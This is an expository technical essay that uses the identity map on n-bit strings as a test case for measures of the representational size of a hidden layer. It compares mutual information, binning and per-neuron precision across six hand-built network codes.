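# The identity map over n-bit strings as a test of measures of representational size

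## What the identity map is and why its size should be n bits

The identity map over n-bit strings is the function that takes a string of n zeros and ones and returns it unchanged. Given 10110010, it returns 10110010. There are 2^n strings of length n, so for n = 8 there are 256.

A neural network, which is a stack of layers of simple units called neurons, can compute this function. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it, usually applies a fixed curve (the activation function) to the sum, and outputs the result. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. For each input string, a hidden layer produces a list of real numbers called its activation vector. The layer's code is the rule that assigns an activation vector to each string, and the decoder is the part of the network that recovers the string from that vector. *Learning Representations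 for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) splits a network at a hidden layer in the same way, with everything up to the layer as its encoder and everything after it as its decoder.

Researchers have proposed many measures of how much a hidden layer represents. These measures are hard to check on ordinary networks because nobody knows the true value for, say, the twentieth layer of an image classifier. For the identity map, we know the true value is n bits. If a measure gives 3 bits or 300 bits for a network that copies 8-bit strings, it is either wrong or measuring something else.

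### The counting argument

A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Three such choices single out one item among eight, and a choice among M equally likely items carries log₂ M bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a teletype with 32 symbols, which needs 5 binary digits per symbol. When the items are not equally likely, the average amount of information is the Shannon entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), summed over all items, where p is an item's probability. If all 2^n strings of n bits are equally likely, every p is 1/2^n, every term is n/2^n, and the entropy is n bits.

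Suppose a hidden layer can produce M activation vectors that count as different, where M is the layer's state count. The decoder receives only the activation vector, so if two strings share one, it gives the same output for both and is wrong on at least one. The decoder can therefore reproduce at most M strings correctly, and if all strings are equally likely, the error rate is at least 1 − M/2^n. For n = 8, a layer with 255 states fails on at least one of the 256 strings, and a layer with 128 states fails on at least half. A layer with 2^n states is enough, because each string can have its own activation vector and the decoder can be a table that maps each vector to its string. The smallest state count that works is therefore 2^n, and its base-2 logarithm is n.

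Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the same bound for sequence models that read a text one token at a time into a memory of fixed size. For texts of L tokens from an alphabet of D, and a memory with |S| possible states, they put the copying error above 1 − |S|/D^L. Their proof relies mainly on the fact that everything the model outputs after reading depends only on its state when the reading ends. The argument supports "at least" rather than "above", because a register that holds the last L tokens and shifts by one at each step copies perfectly with exactly D^L states. By this bound, a model whose memory is more than one bit short of the text's length in bits gets more than half of the texts wrong.

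The bound is on the information a layer must hold, which can be far less than its capacity. Jelassi and colleagues note that a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, but that a model with this capacity may not learn to use it. Eight neurons with 32-bit activations can store 256 bits. To compute the identity map on 8-bit strings, they need to distinguish only 256 states, which takes 8 bits, so a measure of representational size should return 8.

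### The size of a function and the size of a state

One could object that n bits seems too large a size for the identity map, because copying is about the simplest thing a computer can do. The same program, "return the input", works for strings of every length.

The objection uses a different sense of size, the Kolmogorov complexity K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f. For the identity map over all strings, this is a small constant. If the program must also check that its input has exactly n digits, it has to contain n, which takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits by Grünwald and Vitányi's formula. For n = 1,000,000 that is about 30 bits, whereas a layer through which a network copies those strings must hold a million bits.

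Conversely, a function can need a long program but only a small representation. For example, suppose 256 coin flips fill a table with one bit for each 8-bit string, and f returns the bit for its input. Grünwald and Vitányi show by counting programs that at most one 256-bit table in 1,024 has a description of 246 bits or fewer, so nearly every such function needs a long program. But the last hidden layer of a network that computes f has to hold only one bit, the answer.

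Function size has a counterpart in neural networks. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights restricted to multiples of a fixed step δ. The weight norm here is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to a fixed power p. Musat proves that the smallest norm with which such a network can compute f, in units of δ^p, approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program for f, grows. The logarithm appears because a weight of limited precision stores only a few bits in its value but about log₂ N bits in its position in the weight matrix, where N is the number of non-zero weights. If K(f) is a million bits, the network needs a norm of roughly 50,000 units.

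This theorem gives no figure for the identity map, because it holds only in the limit of long programs and the identity map has a short one. But in the constructions behind it, Musat shows that a looped transformer can simulate any Turing machine (the standard formal model of a computer program), so one fixed network, with one fixed weight norm, can copy strings of every length. The looped transformer's weight norm therefore depends on the program, and we shouldn't expect it to be n bits. Its activations do grow with the string, because the network keeps one activation vector at each position, starting with n + 2 positions and adding one at every step. A plain feed-forward network can't reuse its weights from one digit to the next. With one neuron per bit, it needs at least one incoming and one outgoing weight for each digit, so its weight norm does grow with n.

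Jelassi and colleagues make the same distinction between the memory in a model's parameters, which is the same for every input, and the memory in its activations, which depends on the input. In their construction, a two-layer transformer can copy random strings with small error if its width grows with the logarithm of the string's length, while the memory in its activations grows roughly in proportion to the length. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) similarly counts only the state that a machine keeps between observations as memory, and leaves out the rule for updating that state unless the machine stores the rule in the state as well. The n bits of the identity map are likewise the size of a state.

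### Real numbers and mutual information

The counting argument assumes we know which activation vectors count as different. Jelassi and colleagues define a finite set of states, so for them this is settled by definition. But a neural network's activations are, in theory, real numbers, and one real number can encode a string of any length. For example, the string 10110010 placed after a binary point gives the number 0.6953125. To recover the string, the decoder doubles the number, takes the digit in front of the point as the first bit, removes it, and repeats. A single neuron of unlimited precision could hold a million bits this way. The number of neurons in a layer therefore doesn't limit how many states the layer can have, and any difference between two activations, however small, may carry part of the string.

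Mutual information is the standard tool for such questions. The mutual information between an input X and a layer's activation vector T is I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) says this measure is appealing because it has meaningful units and smooth invertible transformations leave it unchanged.

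In a deterministic network, one that always produces the same activations for the same input, this measure degenerates. Suppose first that the input is continuous, say a random number between 0 and 1, and that the layer passes it on unchanged. If both are recorded to k binary digits, they share k bits of information, and since k can be as large as one likes, the mutual information is infinite. Amjad and Geiger prove that this happens for almost every choice of weights when the activation function is smooth and strictly increasing, as sigmoid and tanh are. An activation function that outputs zero for all negative sums can avoid this, because it maps whole ranges of inputs to one value.

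A measure that is infinite for every layer can't distinguish one layer from another. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, compare two functions of a pair of numbers u and v. The first returns the fractional part of u + v, and the second returns the fractional part of 100(u + v). Someone who knows u and v to within a hundredth knows the first result to within about two hundredths, but knows nothing about the second. Yet if u and v are independent and random, then once v is known, u gives infinite information about the result of either function.

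Strings of n bits are discrete, so the mutual information between the input X and the layer's activations T is finite. If all strings are equally likely, H(X) = n. If the layer gives each string its own activation vector, H(X|T) = 0. The mutual information is then exactly n bits, which appears to be the correct size.

The problem is that a layer can reach this value by doing very little. Suppose a single untrained neuron outputs a weighted sum of the eight input digits, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two strings get the same output only if the weights satisfy Σ wᵢdᵢ = 0, where dᵢ is the difference between the two strings' i-th digits and so equals −1, 0 or 1. There are 3^8 − 1 = 6,560 lists of differences that aren't all zero, and they give 3,280 distinct equations, since reversing all the signs in a list leaves its equation unchanged. With probability 1, random real weights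 satisfy none of these equations. The 256 strings therefore get 256 different outputs, and the neuron has a mutual information of 8 bits with its input.

The same thing happens in networks that do something useful. Amjad and Geiger note that for inputs made of zeros and ones, the mutual information can change only when two inputs merge or separate. Goldfeld and colleagues re-examine a network that earlier researchers had trained on 4,096 equally likely inputs. Its true mutual information is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits for all but a vanishing set of weights, so the rises and falls those researchers plotted during training came from their estimation method. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, adds that in networks built to be invertible, every layer has the same mutual information with the input, yet the networks perform well. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026)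 make the same diagnosis in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*. They call the estimation of mutual information in deterministic models with continuous inputs "provably vacuous" and add noise to their networks to make the mutual information finite.

Amjad and Geiger go further and treat the invariance itself as a defect. They describe two networks that sort inputs into two classes. A single threshold on the output separates the classes in one network, while the other requires a more complicated rule. Mutual information is the same for both. It also doesn't measure whether a little noise in the input would change the result.

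The complaint about simplicity is reasonable for what Amjad and Geiger wanted, a quantity to optimise when training a classifier, because such a quantity should favour layers that are easy to read. But a measure of a state's size only needs to reflect how many states there are. Shuffling which string gets which activation vector may make the decoder much more complicated, but there are still 256 vectors for 256 strings. The measured size should therefore stay the same, and it does if we measure it with mutual information.

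The reply does not fix mutual information's failure to account for precision. The random neuron's 256 outputs all lie between 0 and 8, so at least two of them are within 8/255, or about 0.03, of each other. A decoder that can only distinguish values at least 0.05 apart can separate at most 161 values in that range, which is 7.3 bits. The neuron therefore does not support the identity map for that decoder, yet the mutual information is still 8 bits. The tolerance is how far apart two activation vectors may be and still count as the same, and mutual information in effect sets it to zero.

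### When some strings are more common than others

The state count and the entropy agree when all strings are equally likely, and otherwise the entropy is smaller. Suppose that each digit is 1 with probability 0.11, independently of the others. The entropy per digit is 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89), which is 0.50 bits, so an 8-bit string carries 4.0 bits on average. The string 11111111 then appears about once in 47 million draws, but a network that returns every string unchanged still has to keep all 256 activation vectors distinct, and its weights are the same as before. The mutual information drops from 8 bits to 4, while the state count still gives 8.

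According to Shannon's coding theorem, as Grünwald and Vitányi present it, the best code in which no codeword is the beginning of another needs on average between H and H + 1 binary digits per message, where H is the entropy. Here that range is between 4 and 5 digits. The code keeps the average low by giving common messages shorter codewords than rare ones. A hidden layer cannot save space this way, because each string takes up one state whether it is common or rare.

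A layer could save space by making mistakes. The 37 strings with at most two ones account for 95% of draws, so a layer with 37 states, or 5.2 bits, can be right 95% of the time. A layer with 93 states, or 6.5 bits, can cover the strings with at most three ones and be right 99% of the time. The identity map allows no mistakes, so the count is the right standard for it. The standard case uses equally likely strings because the count and the entropy then give the same size.

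### Three checks

A measure can give n bits for one network by luck or because someone tuned it to do so. Three changes to the set-up help detect such cases.

Rescaling multiplies all of a layer's activations by a constant and divides the next layer's weights by the same constant. The network's outputs don't change, so a measure of what the layer represents shouldn't change either. A measure that does change depends on the layer's units. For instance, a measure with a fixed tolerance of 0.5 can tell activations of 0 and 1 apart, but not after a rescaling turns the 1 into 0.1.

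The code can also change while the function stays the same. One network may use a neuron for each bit, another may pack the whole string into one neuron, and a third may keep several copies of every neuron. With a decoder that matches its code, each network still returns every string, so a measure passes this check only if it gives n for all three. A measure that fails depends on some other property of the layer, such as the number of neurons or the spread of their activations, which may be worth knowing but is not the size of the state. Mutual information passes this check and the rescaling check exactly.

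The tolerance is harder to judge, since no measure that uses one can give n bits at every setting. Once the tolerance exceeds the largest distance between any two activation vectors, the whole layer counts as a single state and its size is zero. A measure should give n bits at every tolerance at which a decoder of that precision could still recover all the strings, and fewer bits at larger tolerances. A measure that gives n bits only at one hand-picked tolerance fails, because the result depends on that choice. Mutual information also fails, because it has no tolerance to vary and gives the random neuron 8 bits even for a decoder that can separate at most 161 values.

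## Six networks that compute the same identity map

The recoding check requires networks that output every input string unchanged but represent it in different ways. All six networks below take the digits x₁, …, xₙ as the numbers 0 and 1, pass them through a hidden layer and output the same n digits. Most of their neurons use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative sums to zero. Each worked example uses the string 101, with n = 3. The gap s is the smallest difference between two different values a neuron takes.

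### Codes that give each bit its own neurons

In the one-neuron-per-bit code, neuron i receives digit xᵢ with weight s and outputs hᵢ = s·xᵢ. The activation vector for 101 is (s, 0, s). The decoder multiplies each activation by 1/s to recover the original digits. For n = 8, the layer has eight neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight.

The repeated code uses r copies of each neuron. With r = 4, the string 101 produces four activations of s, then four of 0, then four of s. The decoder averages the four copies of each bit, using outgoing weights of 1/(4s). The code uses 12 neurons for n = 3 and 32 for n = 8. Copies of a bit always agree, so the number of activation vectors stays at 2^n.

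The unequal-scale code also has one neuron per bit, but each neuron has a different weight. For n = 3, the weights from the first digit to the last are 4s, 2s and s, so 101 becomes (4s, 0, s). The decoder's weights are 1/(4s), 1/(2s) and 1/s. For n = 8, the first digit's neuron takes the values 0 and 128s, while the last digit's neuron takes 0 and s.

### Packing the string into one neuron

The single-neuron code is the sum of the activations in the unequal-scale code. For n = 3, the neuron computes h = 4s·x₁ + 2s·x₂ + s·x₃, so h/s is the string read as a binary integer. The string 101 gives h = 5s, and the eight strings give the multiples of s from 0 to 7s. For n = 8, the weights run from 128s down to s, and the values of h run from 0 to 255s.

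One way to decode h is to use one output for each string. Output k has weight 2k/s and bias −k², so its score is 2k(h/s) − k², which equals (h/s)² − (k − h/s)². Since (h/s)² is the same for all outputs, the output whose k is nearest to h/s has the highest score. For 101, the scores of outputs 0 to 7 are 0, 9, 16, 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21, so output 5 is selected, and a last layer converts 5 to binary. If an error shifts h by e·s, the difference between the correct output's score and the highest other score falls from 1 to 1 − 2|e|, so the decoder is correct as long as the error is smaller than s/2.

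Allen and Stork (1993), in *Apparatus for a Neural Network One-out-of-N Encoder/Decoder*, patented a device that works this way. Their encoder outputs j when input j is on, and output k has weight a·k and offset −a·k²/2. With a = 2, this is the score above. They look for functions of k that peak at k = j, and the quadratic is one of several. Another sets the neuron's activation to 2^j, the weight to k·ln 2 and the offset to −2^k. They count the quadratic version's smaller range as an advantage. With 256 inputs, the exponential version would need activations of about 10^77, far beyond the largest 32-bit floating-point number.

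The other decoder has one output per bit. A single threshold on h can recover the first digit, which is 1 exactly when h is above 3.5s. It can't recover the last digit, which alternates between 0 and 1 as h rises. The decoder therefore peels the bits off in order:

- Set y₁ = 1 if h > 3.5s, and subtract 4s·y₁ from h.
- Set y₂ = 1 if the remainder is above 1.5s, and subtract 2s·y₂.
- Set y₃ = 1 if the new remainder is above 0.5s.

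With h = 5s, the first step gives y₁ = 1 and leaves a remainder of s. The remainder is below 1.5s, so y₂ = 0, and above 0.5s, so y₃ = 1. For n = 8 the thresholds are 127.5s, 63.5s and so on down to 0.5s, and each comparison depends on the result of the one before. Every threshold is s/2 from the nearest possible value, so this decoder also works for errors below s/2.

### The one-hot and scrambled codes

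The one-hot code has one neuron for each string. The neuron for string c has weight s from each digit that is 1 in c, weight −s from each digit that is 0 in c, and a bias of s times one minus the number of ones in c. For example, the neuron for 101 computes ReLU(s(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)). This neuron outputs s on the input 101. Each digit that differs from 101 lowers the sum inside the ReLU by s, so the neuron outputs 0 on all other strings. To recover digit i, the decoder adds up the activations of all neurons whose string has a 1 in place i and divides by s. For n = 8, the code has 256 neurons, and the decoder adds up 128 activations for each output.

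The scrambled code uses the same activation vectors as the one-neuron-per-bit code, but a random permutation decides which string gets which vector. For n = 3, one such permutation is:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, in units of s | 011 | 110 | 000 | 101 | 111 | 010 | 100 | 001 |

To compute it, the network needs an extra one-hot layer before the hidden layer. The one-hot neuron for 101 has weight 1 to the middle hidden neuron and 0 to the other two, which produces (0, s, 0). The decoder also needs a one-hot layer, with one neuron for each of the eight hidden vectors. Each output digit adds up the neurons whose strings have a 1 in that position. For n = 8, each extra layer has 256 neurons, but the hidden layer under test still has only eight.

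In the one-neuron-per-bit code, strings that differ in one digit have activation vectors a distance s apart. The scrambled code doesn't preserve these distances. In the table, 100 and 101 differ in one digit, but their vectors differ in two entries, while 000 and 111 differ in all three digits, but their vectors differ in only one entry. Of the 8! = 40,320 permutations for n = 3, only 48 preserve every distance, namely those that reorder the digits, swap 0 and 1 in some positions, or do both. For n = 8, about 10 million of the roughly 10^507 permutations do, so a random permutation almost certainly won't preserve every distance.

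### How far apart the activation vectors are

The usual distance between two activation vectors is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. For n = 8, the six codes compare as follows.

| Code | Neurons | Values per neuron | Gap | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 8 | 2 | s | s | 2.83s |
| Single-neuron | 1 | 256 | s | s | 255s |
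| One-hot | 256 | 2 | s | 1.41s | 1.41s |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 32 | 2 | s | 2s | 5.66s |
| Unequal-scale | 8 | 2 | s to 128s | s | 147.8s |
| Scrambled | 8 | 2 | s | s | 2.83s |

Any two one-hot vectors differ in exactly two neurons, so they are √2·s apart. In the repeated code, changing one digit changes four neurons, so the smallest distance is √4·s = 2s. The largest distance in the unequal-scale code is s·√(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁷) = s·√21,845.

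All six layers have 256 activation vectors, so they have the same size, 8 bits. Every other quantity in the table varies. The codes also differ in how many nearest neighbours each vector has: eight in the one-neuron-per-bit code, one in the unequal-scale code, and all 255 other vectors in the one-hot code.

### Why the absolute size of activations is arbitrary

The distances are in units of s because s can take any positive value. For every positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) uses this property to change a neuron without changing the function, multiplying the neuron's incoming weights w and bias b by α and dividing its outgoing weight a by α. The next layer then receives (a/α)·ReLU(αw·x + αb), which equals a·ReLU(w·x + b), as before. The first check applies this rescaling with one α for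 the whole layer. With α = 0.001, activations of 0 and 1 become 0 and 0.001, the outgoing weights become 1,000, and the network still returns every string.

Rescaling the whole layer preserves ratios of distances, but α can also differ from neuron to neuron. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free positive factor for each hidden neuron, in addition to the freedom to reorder the neurons. For n = 3, the factors 4, 2 and 1 turn the one-neuron-per-bit code into the unequal-scale code, so the two codes are the same network with each neuron scaled differently. Yet for n = 8 the ratio of largest to smallest distance is 2.83 in the first code and 147.8 in the second, so a measure that uses this ratio still depends on how each neuron is scaled.

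Networks without an activation function have even more freedom. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse networks of two linear layers, where one can multiply the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and undo this in the next layer. They choose weights that arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same freedom for linear layers with biases. A rotation is one such matrix, and it preserves all distances. But rotating two neurons of the one-neuron-per-bit code by 45 degrees makes each of them take three values instead of two. So the number of values per neuron, like the gap, can change while the network still computes the same map.

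*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds* points out that this symmetry fails for sigmoid and tanh, whose outputs stay within fixed limits. For the identity map this makes little difference, because each input bit has only two values. A sigmoid neuron with incoming weight w and bias −w/2 outputs two values that are tanh(w/4) apart, so the gap can be any number between 0 and 1. It is 0.76 for w = 4 and 0.01 for w = 0.04, and in both cases the next layer can recover 0 and 1 exactly with a suitable weight and bias.

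One could also object that training favours a particular scale. Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the sum of the squared weights. For the one-neuron-per-bit code that sum is n(s² + 1/s²), which is smallest at s = 1. With n = 8, the sum is 16 at s = 1, about 800 at s = 0.1, and at least 341 for the unequal-scale code at any s. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that in linear networks, all solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same similarities between hidden activation vectors. The repeated code fits this result, since it reaches the same minimum of 16 at s = 1/2, where its smallest distance is 1, the same as for the one-neuron-per-bit code at s = 1.

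But this scale comes from the penalty. If training penalises the squared activations over all 256 strings instead of the incoming weights, the best gap for the one-neuron-per-bit code drops from 1 to 0.30. The function and the number of states are the same under both penalties.

### What number formats allow

On paper the single-neuron code works for any n, but computers store activations with limited precision. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. Marron (2025), in *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design*, gives the rule that a format which stores z binary digits after the leading one has z + 1 significant digits. It can then represent every integer up to 2^(z+1). The limits for a code of consecutive integers starting at zero are:

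| Format | Stored digits (z) | Consecutive integers exact up to | Bits in one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 256 | 8 |
| Half precision | 10 | 2,048 | 11 |
| Single precision | 23 | 16,777,216 | 24 |

The standard case of n = 8 therefore just fits into one bfloat16 neuron. With n = 9, the 128 odd integers between 256 and 512 round to even neighbours. The highest, 511, rounds to 512, which no other string produces, so the 512 strings produce 385 distinct values. Using negative integers as well would add one bit in each format.

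These limits apply only to evenly spaced codes. A bfloat16 number has 16 binary digits and can take 65,279 distinct finite values, enough to encode just under 16 bits. Most of those values cluster around zero, so a code that used all of them would have gaps of very different sizes.

Limited precision also breaks the rescaling symmetry. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it is harmless unless the number becomes too large or too small for the format. But multiplying the integers 0 to 255 by 0.1 merges some activations. The results are multiples of 0.1 up to 25.5, while bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The 96 activations from 16 upwards therefore round to only 77 distinct values, which leaves 237 states in total, or 7.9 bits. The same rescaling preserves the one-neuron-per-bit code because each of its neurons needs only two distinct values.

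The decoder also needs precision, sometimes more than the neuron does. For n = 8, the score 2k(h/s) − k² can be as large as 65,025 while the highest score exceeds the next by only 1, so the scores need 16 significant bits. In single precision, this decoder works exactly up to n = 12, half the 24 bits the neuron can hold. Peeling off bits avoids this problem because its sums never need more bits than h itself, so for n = 8 it works entirely in bfloat16.

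Marron packs several integers into one neuron and uses rounding to unpack them. Each integer has m binary digits, the first of which must be zero. The encoder multiplies the k-th integer by 2^((k−1)m) and adds the results, which puts the integers' digits side by side in one number c. In Marron's example, the integers are 3, 2 and 3 with m = 3, so c = 3 + 2·8 + 3·64 = 211.

Every neuron in the decoder uses the identity as its activation function. To remove the lowest (k−1)m digits of c, the decoder adds 2^(z+(k−1)m) and then subtracts it. The sum is too large for the format to store the low digits, so they are lost. In the example, where z = 9, adding and subtracting 4,096 turns 211 into 208, and adding and subtracting 32,768 turns 211 into 192. The difference between the two results is 16, and dividing it by 8 gives the middle integer, 2.

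In exact arithmetic, adding a number and then subtracting it leaves the original value unchanged. Both copies would still be 211, so their difference would be zero and the network would lose the middle integer. Rounding is the decoder's only nonlinear step, so the decoder would fail on a computer with more precise arithmetic.

The leading zeros, which Marron requires so that the format truncates and doesn't round up, take up space. An 8-bit string sent as eight one-bit integers needs m = 2, and its activations range from 0 to 21,845 instead of 0 to 255. Single precision has room for 12 such integers. Marron notes that the network doesn't compress anything, because the packed neuron contains at least as many digits as the input. Marron also suggests checking whether trained autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow layer) find real regularities or merely pack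 data into fewer variables, which the number of neurons can't show.

### The encoder problem

Researchers have trained networks on a version of this task since the 1980s. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines*, call it the encoder problem and credit Sanjaya Addanki with the suggestion. Exactly one of v input units is on, and the network has to turn on the matching one of v output units through a small group of hidden units. The input and output are one-hot codes, so when v = 2^n the hidden units have to carry n bits. Their network was a Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on the weights. Since each unit is either on or off, perfect communication needs at least log₂ v hidden units.

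With four inputs and two hidden units, the machine found a solution in all 250 tests. With eight inputs and three hidden units, it found all eight codes in 16 of 20 runs and seven in the other four. In those four runs, two of the eight inputs shared a code, so the hidden layer had seven states and held 2.81 bits. Ackley and colleagues also added a spare third hidden unit to a machine with four inputs. Its final codes always differed in at least two units, which raises the smallest distance between codes from s to 1.41s.

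Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used gradient descent to train a network with eight inputs and three hidden units on a task they describe as an identity mapping. They reported the result in 1985, and the report became the chapter *Learning Internal Representations* a year later. Their hidden units were sigmoids and could take any value between 0 and 1, and the solution they print uses 0, 0.5 and 1. Four of its eight activation vectors are (0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0.5). The smallest distance between any two of the eight is 0.71, compared with 1 for a strict binary code. Treating each unit as either on or off would lose a state, because counting 0.5 as off makes (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5) identical, and counting it as on makes (0.5, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0.5) identical.

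The same chapter contains a learned single-neuron code. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to pass two input bits through one hidden unit, and after 5,226 presentations the unit took the values 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for the four inputs. They expected this to work in principle for any number of patterns but to become harder to learn as the differences between activations shrink. Another network was trained to detect whether a six-bit string was symmetric. It learned weights in the ratio 1:2:4 for each half of the string, which gives each of the eight possible halves its own sum. These are the weights of the single-neuron code for n = 3.

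Strict binary codes were harder to learn. In *Learning Without Loss*, Elser (2019) trained networks whose units output only 0 or 1, using a method that satisfies constraints instead of following gradients. It succeeded in 80% of runs for n = 3, 30% for n = 4 and 25% for n = 5, the largest case Elser tried. The task favours none of the (2^n)! ways to assign binary codes to inputs, so a network that solves it will usually have learned something like the scrambled code.

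Others asked how few hidden units are enough to compute the map if the units can take intermediate values. Kruglyak (1990), in *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem*, showed that two are enough for any number of inputs. If the activation vectors lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Phatak et al. (1993), in *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N*, proved that two are also necessary for more than two inputs, yet in the same year Stork and Allen (1993), in *How to solve the N-bit encoder problem with just one hidden unit*, used only one. The results are compatible if they use different criteria for a correct output. When each output has its own threshold, a single hidden unit can isolate only its lowest and highest values. In their patent, Allen and Stork instead pick the largest output, which allows each intermediate value to select its own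 output too.

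## Rounding activations and adding noise

Mutual information fails the tolerance check because it counts every difference between two activations, however small. The two usual remedies are to round each activation to a coarse grid before counting or to add random noise. Both introduce a tolerance, and we can use the identity map to see how much of the result comes from the choice of tolerance.

### Binned entropy

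Binning divides the number line into intervals called bins and replaces each neuron's activation with the number of the bin it falls in. Each input then gives a list of bin numbers, and the binned entropy H(Bin(T)) is the Shannon entropy of these lists over all inputs. With 256 equally likely strings, it is 8 − Σ (c/256) log₂ c, summed over the distinct lists, where c is the number of strings that share a list.

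Suppose every bin has width w and includes its lower edge but not its upper edge. Then two values that differ by w or more never share a bin. In all six codes, any two distinct values of a neuron differ by at least s, so the binned entropy is 8 bits for every w up to s, wherever the grid starts.

Bins of width w = 4s with an edge at zero affect the codes differently. In the one-neuron-per-bit code, each neuron takes only the values 0 and s, which both fall in the first bin, so the binned entropy drops from 8 bits to 0. In the single-neuron code, the 256 values fall into 64 bins of four values each, which gives 6 bits. The unequal-scale code loses the two digits with gaps s and 2s and keeps the other six.

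These figures also depend on where the grid starts. If we move the edges to s/2, 4.5s, 8.5s and so on, an edge lies between 0 and s, and the figure for the one-neuron-per-bit code returns to 8 bits.

| Code | Edge at 0 | Edge at s/2 | Average over all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-neuron-per-bit | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| One-hot | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Repeated (r = 4) | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Unequal-scale | 6 | 8 | 6.75 |
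| Single-neuron | 6 | 6.01 | 6.01 |

Three quarters of the possible grid shifts give 0 bits and the rest give 8, so no single grid gives the average of 2. The 8 is correct, since a decoder with one threshold at s/2 recovers every digit. But it shows that bin width is a poor stand-in for tolerance, because a bin edge can separate two values that are almost equal, while two values nearly 4s apart can share a bin.

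Like a fixed tolerance, a fixed bin width fails the rescaling check. Geiger (2020) points out in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations.

### Bins that follow the activations

An obvious fix is to set the bins from the activations. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* for ReLU networks, whose activations have no upper limit. After training the network, they found the smallest and largest activations that any hidden neuron had reached during training and divided that range into 100 equal bins.

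If one layer sets the range for all the others, rescaling another layer can still push all its activations into the lowest bin. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, made this objection after finding that the largest activations of different layers and training stages could differ by a factor of 100. They placed the bin edges separately for each layer and stage, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. Multiplying a layer by a constant doesn't change the order of its values, so this method passes the rescaling check.

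Using the same bins for every neuron can undercount the bits in the unequal-scale code. With 100 equal bins from 0 to 128s, each bin is 1.28s wide, so both values of the neuron with gap s fall in the same bin and the layer measures 7 bits. With 30 bins, it measures 5. Rescaling each neuron separately turns this code into the one-neuron-per-bit code, which measures 8 bits.

Giving each neuron its own bins, spread evenly between its smallest and largest value, removes this difference. If a neuron has two values, they then always fall in different bins, so five of the six codes give 8 bits with two or more bins, regardless of rescaling. The single-neuron code, however, can have at most 30 states with 30 bins, or 4.9 bits, and needs 256 bins to reach 8. A measure with 30 bins per neuron therefore passes the rescaling check but fails the recoding check.

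These bins also ignore how small a difference is, so the tolerance is in effect zero again for every neuron with two values. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1x and 0.2x and subtracts 0.3x, where x is an input digit. It should always output zero, but in double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, rounding error makes it output about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ when x is 1. Bins fitted to this neuron's range put the two values at opposite ends and count a full bit. If the other seven digits have proper neurons, the layer gets 8 bits, even though any noise larger than that rounding error would erase the eighth digit.

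### Adding up the precision of each neuron

A simpler calculation adds up the bits each neuron needs, which is log₂ v for a neuron that takes v different values. This gives 8 bits for both the one-neuron-per-bit code (8 × 1) and the single-neuron code (1 × 8). But it gives 256 bits for the one-hot code and 32 for the repeated code, because they have 256 and 32 neurons that each need one bit.

These sums correctly measure how much storage the layer needs if each neuron has its own register. They differ from the quantity we want because they ignore the dependence between neurons. In the repeated code, the second, third and fourth copies add no information once we know the first. In the one-hot code, knowing which neuron is active determines the values of the other 255.

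Replacing log₂ v with each neuron's entropy improves the measure for the one-hot code but not for the repeated code, which stays at 32 bits. A one-hot neuron is active for one string in 256, so its entropy is 0.037 bits, and the 256 neurons add up to 9.4 bits. The sum of the entropies equals the entropy of the whole layer only when the neurons are independent, as they are in the one-neuron-per-bit code.

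If we don't know how many values a neuron takes, we might use log₂(range/s + 1), where s is the tolerance. This leaves the four results above unchanged but gives 30.2 bits for the unequal-scale code, because one neuron takes only the values 0 and 128s and the formula also counts the values in between.

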